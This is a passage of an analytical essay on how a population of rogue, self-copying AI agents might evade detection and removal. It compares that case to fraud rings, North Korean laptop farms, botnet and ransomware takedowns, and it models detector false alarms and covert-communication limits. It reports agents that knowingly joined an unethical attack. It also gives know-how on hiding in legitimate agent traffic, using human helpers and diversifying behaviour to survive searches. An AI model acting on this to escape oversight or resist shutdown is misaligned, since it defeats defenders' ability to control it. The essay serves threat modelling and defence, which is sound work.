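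In the survey, frauds by one person, by two people and by three or more all lasted a median of 12 months. If each participant added an equal and independent risk of discovery, as in Grimes's model, a group of three would be found about three times as fast as one person.

The larger groups also took much more money. The median loss was $55,000 for one person, $125,000 for two and $324,000 for three or more. Employees who work together can defeat controls that rely on one person checking another, which may offset the extra risk of a leak. Among the frauds that came to light, larger groups were not caught sooner.

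### North Korea's remote workers and their helpers

North Korea's remote IT workers show how an online operation can depend on people in a particular place. Thousands of them, mostly based in China and Russia, take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities and send much of their pay to their government. A United Nations panel of experts estimated in 2024 that they earned $250 million to $600 million a year. That would rent enough chips to run roughly 3,600 to 13,600 copies of a mid-sized model.

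The workers can write software from anywhere, but an employer usually mails a laptop to a new employee's address. A helper in the right country has to receive the laptop and keep it running at home so that the worker can use it from abroad. Some helpers also handle the worker's pay.

One of these helpers, Christina Chapman, ran a "laptop farm" from a house in Arizona. According to the US Justice Department, the scheme placed workers at 309 US companies, used the stolen identities of 68 Americans and brought in more than $17 million. Agents who searched the house in October 2023 seized more than 90 laptops. She had labelled them with notes matching each one to a company and an identity. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

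The arrangement was a star with Chapman at the centre. Each company saw only one apparently ordinary employee and had no reason to connect that person with anyone at the other 308 companies. The house connected them all, and a single search of it led investigators to much of the operation.

Employers sometimes catch the workers on their own. The security company KnowBe4 reported in July 2024 that it had hired a software engineer who passed four video interviews and a background check. When the engineer's new laptop began loading malware, KnowBe4's security software raised an alarm, and staff cut the machine off within half an hour. Employers in Mandiant's cases took far longer, a median of 122 days.

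Catching one helper doesn't stop the others. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states.

An AI agent could do the remote work itself, replacing the worker abroad, but somebody would still have to receive a laptop or lend an identity. That helper might believe the employer was a foreign company. Police who questioned the helper could then learn about accounts, addresses and payments without learning that an AI was involved.

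### What changes when the members are AI copies

Copies of one model have the same weights, so two copies in the same situation will often do similar things without communicating. This might let a population of copies coordinate with fewer links than a group of people would need.

The incidents of 2026 suggest that the saving may be small. The agents in the Hugging Face case sent around 60 messages and files each, because even agents with the same weights had different information to share. Like the wiki agents, they also used a common message board. This had the same weakness as the hub of a star network, since anyone who could read the board could learn about all the agents that used it.

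#### Who would inform

Employees' tips exposed roughly a quarter of the frauds in ACFE's survey. An AI population with no human members would avoid the risk of a human member informing on it. People inform on their partners for a shorter sentence or a reward, or because of a quarrel, and it's hard to see what the police could offer an AI copy that would matter to it in the same way.

A copy might still inform because its developer trained it to be honest or to avoid harm. Many other copies would then probably be willing to inform too, so a large population would be unlikely to keep its secret for long. But the agents in the Hugging Face attack joined in even when they recognised that it was unethical, so defenders shouldn't count on copies to inform.

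Outsiders could still report the population. Tips from customers and vendors exposed about one in seven of the frauds in the survey, and a population that earned and spent money would also have customers and vendors.

#### What a captured copy reveals

Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2008), in *Interrogation Methods and Terror Networks*, argue that a network's vulnerability depends partly on how much the authorities can learn from the people they detain. A prisoner can refuse to talk, but investigators who capture a copy of a rogue AI may find its instructions, memory files and message records, although some of these may be encrypted. If they also have its weights, they can run it as often as they like and see how it responds to different situations.

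Defenders could infiltrate a rogue population by running the same model as its members. An undercover police officer has to win the trust of people who may know one another well. The defenders' agent would write and reason much like a real member, and the others might have no personal history that would help them tell the difference.

The copies' shared weaknesses would also help defenders. A decoy or misleading message that fools one copy will probably fool many others. The copies may also reuse the same names, phrases and working methods, as the wiki agents did.

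Dividing a network into cells protects AI copies less than it protects people. If the police catch one member of a human network of 100 separate pairs, that person can expose only one other. If the members are AI copies, what investigators learn from one pair may help them recognise the other 99, because they can search for similar behaviour instead of following links.

How much time this would gain depends on the share of the population that defenders can find and remove. If they remove a share s all at once, the population needs

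doubling time × log₂(1/(1 − s))

to return to its earlier size, provided that the remaining copies multiply as fast as before.

| Share removed | Time to recover, doubling every 10 days | Time to recover, doubling every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 days | 100 days |
| 90% | 33 days | 332 days |
| 99% | 66 days | 664 days |

Even removing 99% of a fast-growing population would gain defenders only about two months. They could search again, but the survivors would tend to be copies the first search missed because they behaved differently. Copies can come to behave differently without planning to, since they build up different memories and work on different tasks.

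Attribution would also be difficult if the population ran on a popular open-weight model. Its copies would behave in many of the same ways as every other copy of that model, including those that companies and private users run for ordinary work. Investigators would need to find something that only the rogue copies shared, such as a particular set of instructions or a reused account.

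## Legitimate AI agents as background

Investigators looking for copies of a rogue AI have to tell them apart from agents that companies and private users run on purpose. The number of these legitimate agents grew quickly in 2026. They could make a rogue population harder to find, but they have also led website operators and security companies to watch agents more closely.

### How much web traffic is automated

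More than half of the traffic reaching websites on Cloudflare's network is automated, and AI agents are the fastest-growing part of it, according to Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026). More than 20% of the web uses that network, so Cloudflare sees far more traffic than most observers. The Next Web's *Dead internet theory becomes measurable fact as AI agents flood the web* reports that the automated share passed 50% in June and reached nearly 58% of requests for web pages. In March, Cloudflare's chief executive had predicted that automated traffic would not pass 50% until the end of 2027, according to Fortune.

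The date of the crossover depends on what Cloudflare counts. In its review of 2025, which PPC Land summarised, people made 43.5% of requests for web pages, so automated requests were already ahead by that measure. Most of the automated requests came from ordinary non-AI bots, such as programs that copy prices or check whether a site is working, which made 47.9% of all requests. Google's crawler, which collects pages both for search and for training AI, made 4.5%, and other AI bots made 4.2%.

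Many AI bots are crawlers, which only collect pages. Agents that click, fill in forms and buy things for somebody are much rarer. Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, counted 9.8 million visitors to sites that use Telltale Bot, a small detection service. Of these visitors, 0.2% were agents of this kind and 44% were bots.

| Observer | What it counts | Automated share | AI share |
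|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, mid-2026 | All requests for web pages | About 58% | Not given |
| Cloudflare, late 2026 | Requests for JSON, a data format that running web pages often use | 39% | Not given |
| Telltale Bot, November 2026 | Visitors whose software runs a page's JavaScript code | 44% | 0.2% (agents acting for a person) |
| 51Degrees, September 2026 | All web traffic | Not given | 13% (AI bots) |

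Packer points out that simple crawlers don't run JavaScript, which explains most of the gap between the 44% and Cloudflare's higher figure. Telltale Bot has only a few dozen customers, and sites that sign up for bot detection probably get more bot traffic than most. *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) is the source of the 13% figure and also reports that visits from bots harvesting content for AI rose by more than 60% in a year.

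Agent traffic is growing much faster than that. HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) reports that it grew 27% in August alone. DataDome, another security company, measured a 41.5% rise in the third quarter (Pogorelec, 2026, *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*). HUMAN also found that traffic from agents that take actions on websites grew 7,851%, or about 80-fold, over a year, though from a very low level.

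The mix of agents changes quickly too. In August, the Comet browser sent 40.7% of the agent traffic that HUMAN saw. By October its share had fallen to 3.6%, and Meta's agent Muse, which does not appear in HUMAN's August breakdown, sent 59% (Rijo, 2026, *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*). A detector trained in August to recognize normal agent traffic would have been badly out of date by October.

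All these counts include only automation that observers can recognise. Observers might count a rogue agent using an ordinary browser as a person, or as one more bot. The figures therefore describe the background activity that a rogue population could hide in, but don't show whether one is already there.

The amount of background agent traffic also varies from place to place. DataDome's network recorded 7.9 billion AI agent requests in January and February 2026, according to TechIntelPro (2026). The 13,000 edits that OpenAI's agents made to the German wiki in a week stood out because the wiki was almost unused, but they would have been about one in 70,000 of the requests DataDome recorded in an average week.

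### Why accurate detectors produce mostly false alarms

When rogue agents are very rare, even an accurate detector will flag mostly legitimate ones. Suppose ten out of one million agents are rogue, and a detector catches 99% of rogue agents but wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate ones. It will flag about 1,010 agents, of which only about ten, or 1%, are rogue.

The detector is still useful. If investigators check the flagged agents in random order, they will reach the first rogue one after about 92 checks on average, compared with about 91,000 without the detector. But if each check takes one analyst a day, a team of ten could take nine days to do 92 checks, and a fast-growing rogue population could almost double in that time.

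A second signal can remove most of the false alarms. Each signal changes the odds that an agent is rogue:

odds after a flag = odds before × (share of rogue agents flagged ÷ share of legitimate agents flagged).

In the example, a flag from the detector multiplies the odds that an agent is rogue by 0.99 ÷ 0.001 = 990. The odds start at 1 to 99,999 and rise to about 1 to 101. A second flag, from a signal that is just as accurate and independent of the first, multiplies them by 990 again, to nearly 10 to 1.

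| Second signal | Rogue agents flagged by both | Legitimate agents flagged by both | Share that are rogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first detector only) | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Independent, equally accurate | 9.8 | 1 | 91% |
| Independent, catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 8.9 | 10 | 47% |
| Equally accurate, but repeats half of the first detector's false alarms | 9.8 | 500 | 2% |

When detection programs are used together, their independence matters more than their accuracy. Two programs that both flag heavy activity at night will wrongly flag many of the same legitimate agents that work at night. A program that uses network records and one that uses payment records are more likely to make different mistakes, but different companies usually hold those records.

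More legitimate agents make rogue agents harder to find. With ten million agents instead of one million, the first detector would produce about 10,000 false alarms but catch the same number of rogue agents. Rogue agents become easier to find as their own population grows, so a large background protects a small rogue population much better than a large one. If 1,000 of the original million agents were rogue, about half of the flagged agents would be rogue, even without a second signal.

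### The square-root law

In some simple cases, mathematicians have worked out exactly how much a sender can hide in background noise. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) analyzes a sender who transmits a message over a noisy radio channel while someone else watches the channel. The watcher takes n readings, one for each time the sender could use the channel, and then decides whether they contain only noise.

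The watcher can make two kinds of mistake, a false alarm or a missed message. If the watcher just guesses, the probabilities of the two mistakes add up to 1. The sender wants to keep the sum close to 1, so that watching is hardly better than guessing. Bash and colleagues prove that the sum is at least

1 − (P/2N) × √(n/2),

where P is the power of the signal and N is the power of the noise at the watcher's receiver. (The bound holds for weak signals.) To keep the sum above 0.9 over 10,000 readings, the sender can use a signal with about 0.28% of the noise's power. Over a million readings, the limit falls to about 0.028%. The sender has 100 times as many chances to send but must make each signal ten times weaker, so the total amount of information rises only tenfold.

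Under the square-root law, the amount of information someone can send undetected grows with the square root of the number of channel uses. This is because random fluctuations in the noise partly cancel out over many readings, while even a weak signal keeps adding up. A sender who tries to exceed the limit by a growing factor as the number of uses increases will eventually face near-certain detection, unless the signal is too weak for the receiver to read reliably.

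*Covert Communications on Poisson Packet Channels* (2016) applies the idea to network traffic. Someone adds packets, the small units in which networks carry data, to someone else's stream of randomly timed packets. The watcher can see when packets pass but not what they contain. The number of extra packets that can go unnoticed again grows with the square root of the number of legitimate ones. If the legitimate stream averages a million packets, its total naturally varies by about 1,000, so a few hundred extra packets would be hard to notice, while 10,000 would be obvious.

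#### Why it is only an analogy

The law assumes that the watcher knows exactly how the noise behaves, but nobody has a stable description of normal traffic from AI agents on the internet. A watcher who is unsure what is normal may miss much more than the law allows. *Covert Communications on Renewal Packet Channels* (2016) also describes a case with different rules, in which hidden information grows in direct proportion to the traffic.

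Other assumptions in the theory make hiding look easier than it would be. The theory's watcher only listens, while a cloud company can ask a customer for identification or cut off an account. Real defenders can look at payments, contracts and complaints from victims as well as traffic. The theory is also about sending a secret message, which takes far less activity than renting computers and earning money to pay for them.

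A larger background of legitimate agents may hide more rogue activity in total, but only if that activity is a smaller share of the traffic. If the square-root law applied to the 80-fold growth that HUMAN measured, a rogue population could be about nine times larger without being noticed, but its share of agent traffic would have to fall to about a ninth of what it was.

A growing rogue population could also become too large to hide. If agent traffic kept growing at August's rate of 27% a month, the square-root law would let hidden activity grow by about 13% a month. A population that doubles every 100 days grows by about 23% a month, so it would eventually be exposed. If hidden activity could instead grow in proportion to agent traffic, the same population could stay hidden for as long as traffic kept growing at that rate. A population that doubles every 10 days grows eightfold in a month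 and would become too large to hide in either case.

### Twelve signs of AI outside human control

*Signals in the Noise*, published in June 2026, draws on interviews with 14 specialists, including security engineers, people who deploy advanced models and investigators who track weapons programmes from public sources. It covers two scenarios. In one, an agent escapes and gathers resources. In the other, a deliberately deployed agent gradually goes beyond what its operators intended.

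The researchers identified 12 observable traces and rated each for feasibility, meaning how practical it is to monitor, and for its value in detection.

| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that users post publicly, showing an AI manipulating people or refusing to comply | High | High |
| Work far more thorough than the task needs, or great skill applied to a trivial goal | High | High |
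| Network traffic to companies that run AI models | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide what an AI is really doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copying across computers | Low (high with regulatory access) | High |
| Purchasing records, budgets and official filings that show an institution's use of AI drifting | High | Medium |
| Public code, leaked access keys and unauthorised AI tools | High | Medium |
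| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| Security checks on companies that supply agents | Medium | Medium |
| Habits in how agents set up computers, such as preferred domain names and wording | Medium | Medium |
| Unusual chains of decisions | Medium | Medium |
| Non-stop activity or inhuman speed | Medium | Low |

Copying across computers is the trace most directly connected to a rogue population and the hardest for outsiders to see. Cloud companies and network operators hold most of the relevant records. The rating for copying rises from low to high if regulators can obtain those records, the largest difference the researchers describe.

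#### The signals experts trusted

Three interviewees assessed how an agent's behaviour might reveal it, and all three considered its output the most reliable clue. A human attacker usually does only as much work as necessary. One expert said that a person disguising a piece of software might disguise a single function, while an AI might disguise the entire program. A highly skilled attack on an unimportant target would also be suspicious. Another interviewee, a cybersecurity director, trusted traffic to model providers most.

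The experts trusted timing least. Agents can work around the clock and act faster than people, but an agent could keep human hours, and some tasks would produce ordinary timing anyway. One interviewee, a software engineer, thought it would be "futile" to look for technical differences between agents and people, and recommended using the methods that already work against human attackers.

The researchers made these judgements without knowing of any confirmed case of a fully autonomous AI carrying out a rogue attack. The wiki incident, which came to light ten weeks later, is a partial test of the judgements. The posters' speed helped identify them as AI, so timing can be useful against agents that don't try to disguise it. Volunteers found the related sites through shared names and phrases, a type of clue that the study rated only medium.

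Thorough work is also a weaker sign of a rogue AI now that so many people use agents for legitimate tasks. An agent that rewrites a whole program when asked for a small change may be a badly supervised coding assistant. Thoroughness may distinguish AI from people fairly well, but it doesn't show that an AI is outside anyone's control.

#### Reports from users

One of the two traces rated high for both feasibility and value already has a working example. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected more than 183,000 publicly shared conversations with AI systems. It found 698 credible incidents of scheming-related behaviour, such as deceiving users or getting around safeguards, between October 2025 and March 2026. *Signals in the Noise* reports that the monthly number rose 4.9-fold over the period. Some of that rise could be due to more people using agents or posting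 about them.

This method works because a user sees what the AI is doing and decides to share it. A rogue population would have no such user, although its customers, helpers and victims might post their conversations with it. Public incident databases accept such reports, but no government or company has committed to investigating them.

One interviewee explained that security teams also don't usually record whether an attack involved AI, because knowing this doesn't help with the immediate job of stopping the attack. Without those records, they can't measure how well any of the behavioural clues work.

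### Making legitimate agents identifiable

If most legitimate agents could prove who they were, defenders could concentrate on the rest. In the earlier example, suppose 95% of the million agents carried a valid identity and defenders ran the detector only on those without one. If all ten rogue agents lacked an identity, false alarms would fall from 1,000 to 50, and about 17% of the flagged agents would be rogue instead of 1%. If only half of the legitimate agents carried an identity, about 2% of the flagged agents would be rogue, so identification helps most when nearly all legitimate agents use it.

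#### Signed requests

Most web software identifies itself with a user-agent string, a line of text that names the program and that anyone can copy. HUMAN Security's *The CISO's Guide to AI and Agentic Traffic* reports that a significant portion of the requests labeled as coming from ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity bots originated outside those companies' networks. DataDome counted 16.4 million requests falsely labeled as coming from one of Meta's bots, and 7.9 million falsely labeled as coming from one of OpenAI's.

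A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake than an agent's name. The agent's operator keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. The agent signs each request with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. An impostor who copies the agent's name can't produce a valid signature without the private key.

In a study of how to detect AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) recommend lasting identities of this kind for agents that deal with power companies and other critical infrastructure. They want governments to require or encourage these identities, and to agree on common standards before companies settle on incompatible ones. The identities would produce records of agent activity "where almost none currently exists".

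There don't seem to be published figures for how many agents sign their requests, but the available evidence suggests that identification is far from complete. HUMAN Security still relies partly on behaviour to identify agents. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear's *Content Independence Day, one year on* calls for bots to identify themselves verifiably and declare why they are collecting pages. It reports that more than a third of crawler activity on Cloudflare's network comes from bots that mix purposes, so website owners can't tell why one of these bots is visiting. Cloudflare hopes to bring that share close to zero by mid-2027.

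Operators also have a reason not to identify their agents. HUMAN's customers blocked 21.9% of agent traffic in August, a record. An agent that passes for a person may get into sites that would block it if it identified itself. Websites could change this by giving signed agents better access than unsigned ones.

#### Registration

A signature shows only which key signed a request. A register of agents could connect that key to a responsible person or company. *Signals in the Noise* lists central registers among the basic controls for agents that companies run in the cloud, but these registers cover only a company's own agents. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments to prepare for matching agent identities across organisations, which suggests that no general system for doing so exists yet.

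Even with registration, a rogue population could still use someone else's identity. An agent running in a hijacked cloud account might inherit the owner's credentials, and a human helper could register agents in their own name. But a registered identity would connect the agents' activity to an account that investigators could examine and the operator could cancel.

#### Decoys

Decoys work without the cooperation of legitimate agents. A fake server or password has no legitimate use, so an agent that tries to break into the server or log in with the password is suspicious. This greatly reduces false alarms, but ordinary crawlers and security scanners also visit decoys. Defenders still have to sort through the requests, as Symantec's researchers did.

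Several security companies already run decoy AI services. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose decoys designed to attract AI agents and reveal how the agents work. They urge operators of existing decoys to begin collecting data on agents, so collecting it probably isn't standard practice yet.

### More cover or more monitoring

The argument that legitimate agents provide cover is strongest for activity that looks ordinary by itself. For example, it is now normal for a software developer's computer to be in constant contact with a model provider. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect hostile agents to blend in with the legitimate ones already working inside a network. They also point out that attackers can spread their requests across several models and companies, so that no single company sees enough to recognise the operation.

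Open-weight models provide similar cover. *Signals in the Noise* cites a study of 8,608 collections of models on Hugging Face with deliberately weakened safety training. People had downloaded these models 43.1 million times, so finding one on a server is weak evidence of a rogue population.

People may also pay less attention to agents as they get used to them. Several interviewees in the study expected users to check agents' work less carefully as the agents proved useful. An employee who finds an unfamiliar agent on a company server may assume that a colleague installed it.

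However, more agents make more mistakes for people to notice and give people more reason to pay for monitoring. The researchers argue that wider use of AI creates more observable signals. Cloudflare, HUMAN and DataDome all sell tools for monitoring and controlling agents. HUMAN's customers blocked a record share of agent traffic in the same month that agent traffic itself reached a record.

Model providers can sometimes find hostile agents among very large numbers of ordinary users, at least when they can read the agents' requests. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that was using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, with AI agents doing 80–90% of the work. Anthropic believed the group was working for the Chinese state.

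Most new website monitoring is for purposes such as stopping fraud in shops or controlling who copies publishers' articles, rather than finding rogue AIs. Once a shop has blocked an unfamiliar agent, it has little reason to find out who runs it. Blocking therefore does little to help anyone recognise a rogue population unless the shop shares what it saw. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an international exchange where model providers, cloud companies and others could combine their records. This could provide the independent second signal that a single company usually lacks.

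Monitoring of agent traffic is also uneven. Online shops, media and travel sites received more than 98% of the agent traffic that HUMAN Security observed in August, while financial services received 0.4%. Those shares partly reflect who buys HUMAN's products. If they are roughly typical, an agent reading product pages can blend in with many others, but one trying to open a bank account still stands out.

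For now, the growing number of legitimate agents probably helps a small rogue population more than it hurts. More legitimate agents produce more false alarms, while better identification and shared records require many companies to cooperate. This advantage shrinks as the rogue population grows, because rogue agents make up a larger share of the agents that detectors flag. A larger population also has to deal more often with banks and cloud companies, which have more reason than shops to ask who their customers are.

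## Operations that defenders know about but do not stop

The models so far assume that defenders remove whatever they detect. In practice, police and security companies leave many operations running long after finding them. If defenders detect each cell of a rogue population at a rate of d per day but remove only a share q of the cells they detect, the population shrinks only when qd exceeds its growth rate, g. If defenders take seven days on average to detect a cell, they would have to remove more than 49% of the cells they detect to shrink a population that would otherwise double every 10 days, or more than 5% if it would double every 100.

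Nobody knows what q would be for rogue AI, but crime offers plenty of examples in which it is low.

### Why detected operations survive

An operator may live in a country that won't arrest or extradite them. Police elsewhere can seize the operator's servers, but the operator keeps the software, the skills and usually the money. But criminals now have fewer safe places to put servers. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam and malware, reports that some heavily abused networks began removing botnet control servers more effectively in the second half of 2025. Police shut down CrazyRDP, a Dutch hosting company that served criminals.

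The owners of hijacked devices often don't clean them, because an infected TV box still works. If police take a botnet from its operators, the devices remain vulnerable and someone else can hijack them. After one FBI takedown, rival criminals seized nearly 95,000 of the freed devices, according to Hamid's *FBI takes down major botnet but accidentally frees 95,000 devices*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

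Defenders generally can't clean infected devices themselves, because in the United States and many other countries it is a crime to enter someone's computer without permission, even to remove malware. Police can ask a court for a warrant. The FBI did this before it deleted the PlugX malware from about 4,200 US computers, in an operation announced in January 2025. But a US warrant doesn't give the FBI authority over computers in other countries.

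Takedowns are also a lot of work. Team Cymru (2026), a company that sells data on internet threats, says they require years of quiet intelligence sharing between people who trust one another. Akamai says its part in the March 2026 operation against Aisuru and Kimwolf began in late 2025, more than a year after the first sighting of Aisuru. Police have many other cases and can easily put off one against a botnet whose victims each lose a little.

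Finally, operators can rebuild. SecurityWeek reported in February 2026 that SystemBC, malware that relays criminals' traffic through infected machines, had infected 10,000 devices after surviving a police takedown.

### Kimwolf after the seizure and the arrest

The 2026 action against Kimwolf was about as thorough as botnet takedowns get, because an arrest in May followed the seizure in March. Canada later extradited the suspect to the United States.

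CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* reports that Kimwolf was still active months after the seizure. Unit 42 found a new version that had been running since February, a month before the police acted. Its designers had made the control system much harder to seize, and the researchers traced the servers behind it to Russia.

It isn't clear whether the original operators built this version or somebody else adopted the name and the code. The arrest would have done little to stop a new group. The botnet's continued activity also doesn't show how many of its two million devices it kept, so the takedown may have shrunk it a lot.

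### LockBit's two-year recovery

LockBit is a ransomware group that supplies software to other criminals, called affiliates, who carry out the attacks. The group takes 20% of each ransom and the affiliate keeps the rest. Trend Micro's *Operation Cronos Aftermath* describes LockBit as by far the biggest criminal group of its kind in 2023. On the evening of 19 February 2024, LockBit's websites went offline, and within about an hour they displayed a notice that police had taken control.

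Police made several arrests but never caught the group's administrator, known as LockBitSupp. In May 2024, US and British authorities named him as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian national. Russia's constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens.

| Date | LockBit's activity |
|---|---|
| Before February 2024 | 20–30% of all victims that ransomware groups listed publicly |
| December 2024 to April 2025 | 4,442 messages to and from victims; 75 people with access to its control panel |
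| September 2025 | A dozen known victims; new version of its software |
| January to March 2026 | 163 listed victims, 8% of the total |

The second row comes from records stolen from LockBit and leaked, which Arete's *LockBit Ransomware Leak 2025 Exposes Internal Data* analyses. The records show that the group was negotiating ransoms again within ten months of the police action. The security company Check Point identified the dozen victims in September 2025. Its research team's *The State of Ransomware Q3 2025* gives LockBit's earlier share, and the team's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* gives the latest figures.

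Ransomware groups listed 977 victims in the first quarter of 2024. If that was a typical quarter, LockBit's earlier share would have been about 195 to 293 victims, and by early 2026 it had regained between 56% and 84% of that level. Groups can exaggerate their lists, and victims who pay quickly may never appear on them.

The operation set LockBit back by about two years, but it did not reduce ransomware overall. Two other groups, RansomHub and then Qilin, tried to take over LockBit's affiliates, and the number of listed victims across all groups was 117% higher in early 2026 than two years earlier. A newer group, The Gentlemen, went from 40 victims to 166 in a single quarter.

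### Scam compounds that everyone knew about

Unlike botnet operators and ransomware groups, Cambodia's scam compounds do not try to hide where they are. They are large walled sites with security guards, where workers, many of them trafficked, defraud people around the world through fake romances and investments. In 2025, Amnesty International's *Cambodia* reported that more than two-thirds of the compounds it had identified kept operating after police raids.

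Cambodia's government began a year-long crackdown on scam compounds in July 2025. By April 2026, Amnesty International had identified 86 compounds, up from 53 a year earlier (The Straits Times, *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says*, 2026). Some of the increase may reflect better research rather than new compounds. The government had intervened at only 24 of the 86 sites (Reuters, *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centres still operating despite crackdowns*, 2026). Amnesty blames collusion between police and gangs for helping compounds avoid raids (*Cambodia*, 2026). The government rejected the report.

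In August 2026, Cambodia announced that it had eradicated the compounds. Officials said they had investigated 793 suspected locations, raided 624 and detained nearly 30,000 suspects, 3,477 of whom were in pretrial detention. The raids probably included many sites too small for Amnesty's list. ABC News' *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds* (2026) quotes an anti-trafficking consultant who called confidence in the claim "severely misplaced". But calls for help to Blue Dragon, a charity that helps trafficking victims, had fallen drastically, so the crackdown seems to have closed at least some compounds.

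Much of Cambodia's scam business moved elsewhere after the crackdown. Le (2026), in *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread*, found scam operators regrouping in hotels and apartments in Cambodia and in countries as far away as Georgia and Nigeria. Two alleged kingpins had been extradited, but Mark Taylor, the consultant quoted by ABC News, told Le that the authorities had avoided acting against the vast majority of the bosses. Experienced managers were advertising for new jobs on Telegram.

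Restarting is cheap because other criminals sell scripts, stolen data and money-laundering services. A Vietnamese investigator told Le that setting up a 15-person operation in Vietnam would cost less than $4,000. In October, Vietnamese police charged 89 people over a scam run from a rented hotel with equipment brought from Cambodia. At the investigator's rate, an operation that size would cost about $24,000 to set up. Police estimate that the group they charged stole nearly $2 million.

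### Conficker, a takedown that lasted

In 2009, companies and researchers worked with domain registries around the world to keep the operators of the Conficker botnet from using the domain names that infected machines contacted for orders. They could not arrest the operators or clean the machines, but the operators eventually abandoned the botnet.

Asghari and colleagues found nearly a million machines still infected with Conficker six years later. Governments had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but the centres had made no visible difference. The number of infected machines had halved only about once every two years, a removal rate of roughly 0.1% a day. Clean-up that slow could not shrink even an AI population that doubled every 100 days, growing by about 0.7% a day.

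The defenders against Conficker succeeded because its operators depended on something the defenders could take and hold. LockBit, by contrast, could replace its websites, and the scam bosses could rent another hotel. It also mattered that Conficker's operators chose to give up. They had hardly used it, and the attention may have made its risk to them greater than its value.

The same method would work against rogue agents that send their queries to a model elsewhere, since they can't do much without it. It would work less well against full copies, because a full copy that loses contact with the others can carry on alone, unlike an infected PC, which is harmless without orders.

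### Which obstacles would protect a rogue AI

| Obstacle | Would it apply to a rogue AI population? |
|---|---|
| Operators beyond the reach of police | There would be no operator to arrest, and any surviving copy could rebuild |
| Owners who don't clean their devices | Less than for TV boxes, because AI chips are expensive and their owners want to use them |
| Legal limits | Yes, unless governments used emergency powers, and borders would still matter |
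| Cost and low priority | Yes at first, but probably much less once governments recognised the threat |
| Fast rebuilding | Yes, limited mainly by the supply of chips and money |

Arrests are one of the few things that sometimes work against criminal operations, but with a rogue AI there would be no one to arrest. Police can also frighten criminals into quitting, as may have happened with Conficker, but it is hard to see what would deter an AI copy that did not care about punishment. One experienced person still at large was enough to bring LockBit back. Every full copy of a rogue AI would have the same abilities, so defenders would have to find nearly all of them.

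LockBit also had to persuade affiliates to work with it again after police infiltrated its systems, which probably slowed its recovery. Copies of one model might not need to rebuild that kind of trust. If defenders destroyed a population built on an open-weight model, the model would still be online for another population to use.

On the other hand, no state might want to protect a rogue AI. Russia can tolerate ransomware groups that mostly attack foreigners, but an AI population outside anyone's control could turn on any country. Governments that agreed on this could deny rogue AIs the kind of safe havens that criminals rely on. They might also spend far more on fighting rogue AIs than they do on fighting botnets, much as they spend far more on counterterrorism than on fighting fraud.

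I find this argument fairly convincing for a large, widely recognised threat, but it depends on states believing one another. A government accused of hosting rogue agents might suspect a trick to get inspectors into its data centres. It might also want to capture the agents and use them. If Amnesty is right about Cambodia, police can also shelter an operation that their own government has promised to destroy.

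#### When it looks like ordinary crime

Defenders would probably not respond to a young population as they would to a recognised rogue AI. A few hundred copies on hijacked servers would look much like the criminal agent that Symantec caught, or like any other theft of computing power. Copies that earned money through scams would look like other scammers. Investigators would then give the case the same priority as an ordinary crime, with the usual delays.

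Authorities took 19 months to act against the Aisuru botnet after its first sighting. In that time, a rogue AI population that doubled every 100 days would grow about 55-fold, if it could find enough chips.

Ordinary crime-fighting would still remove some of the agents. When a cloud company closes an account for using a stolen credit card, it stops every copy running on that account, whether or not it knows they are AI agents. If this happened often enough, the population would shrink even if nobody recognised it as a group of AI agents. But companies close these accounts one at a time, and nobody would be looking for the remaining copies.

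### No agreed point for declaring an emergency

The larger response therefore depends on somebody deciding that a series of odd crimes is an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American policy research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. AI companies' safety frameworks differed on how to escalate risks, and governments had no common way to analyse them. The report also warned that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem.

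A year later, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) described what can happen without such thresholds. Groups of 15 to 20 senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members in an invented crisis in which criminals were using a government-backed AI model for large numbers of cyberattacks. Participants spent time debating whether this was a national crisis or a routine problem when they could have been responding.

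The exercise then introduced an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. In the first half, the government could pressure the developer, but it lost that leverage with the open model. The attackers were people, so the exercise didn't test a response to rogue AI. It still supports the worry about early populations, because the officials had trouble classifying the attacks even though they knew AI was involved.

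The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a scale of warning levels that could help. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in deployed systems, level 4 covers widespread incidents, strategic concealment or measurable harm, and level 5 means control has fundamentally broken down and corrective measures don't work. A government that waited for level 5 would have few options left, so the scale would be most useful if governments agreed beforehand how to respond at each lower level.

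### The attribution problem in RAND's exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of Robot Insurgency, an exercise RAND ran in 2025. Four groups of 11 to 14 people, including current and former US officials and policy analysts, played members of the National Security Council advising the president.

The exercise opened with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. In the second part, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread through computer systems worldwide.

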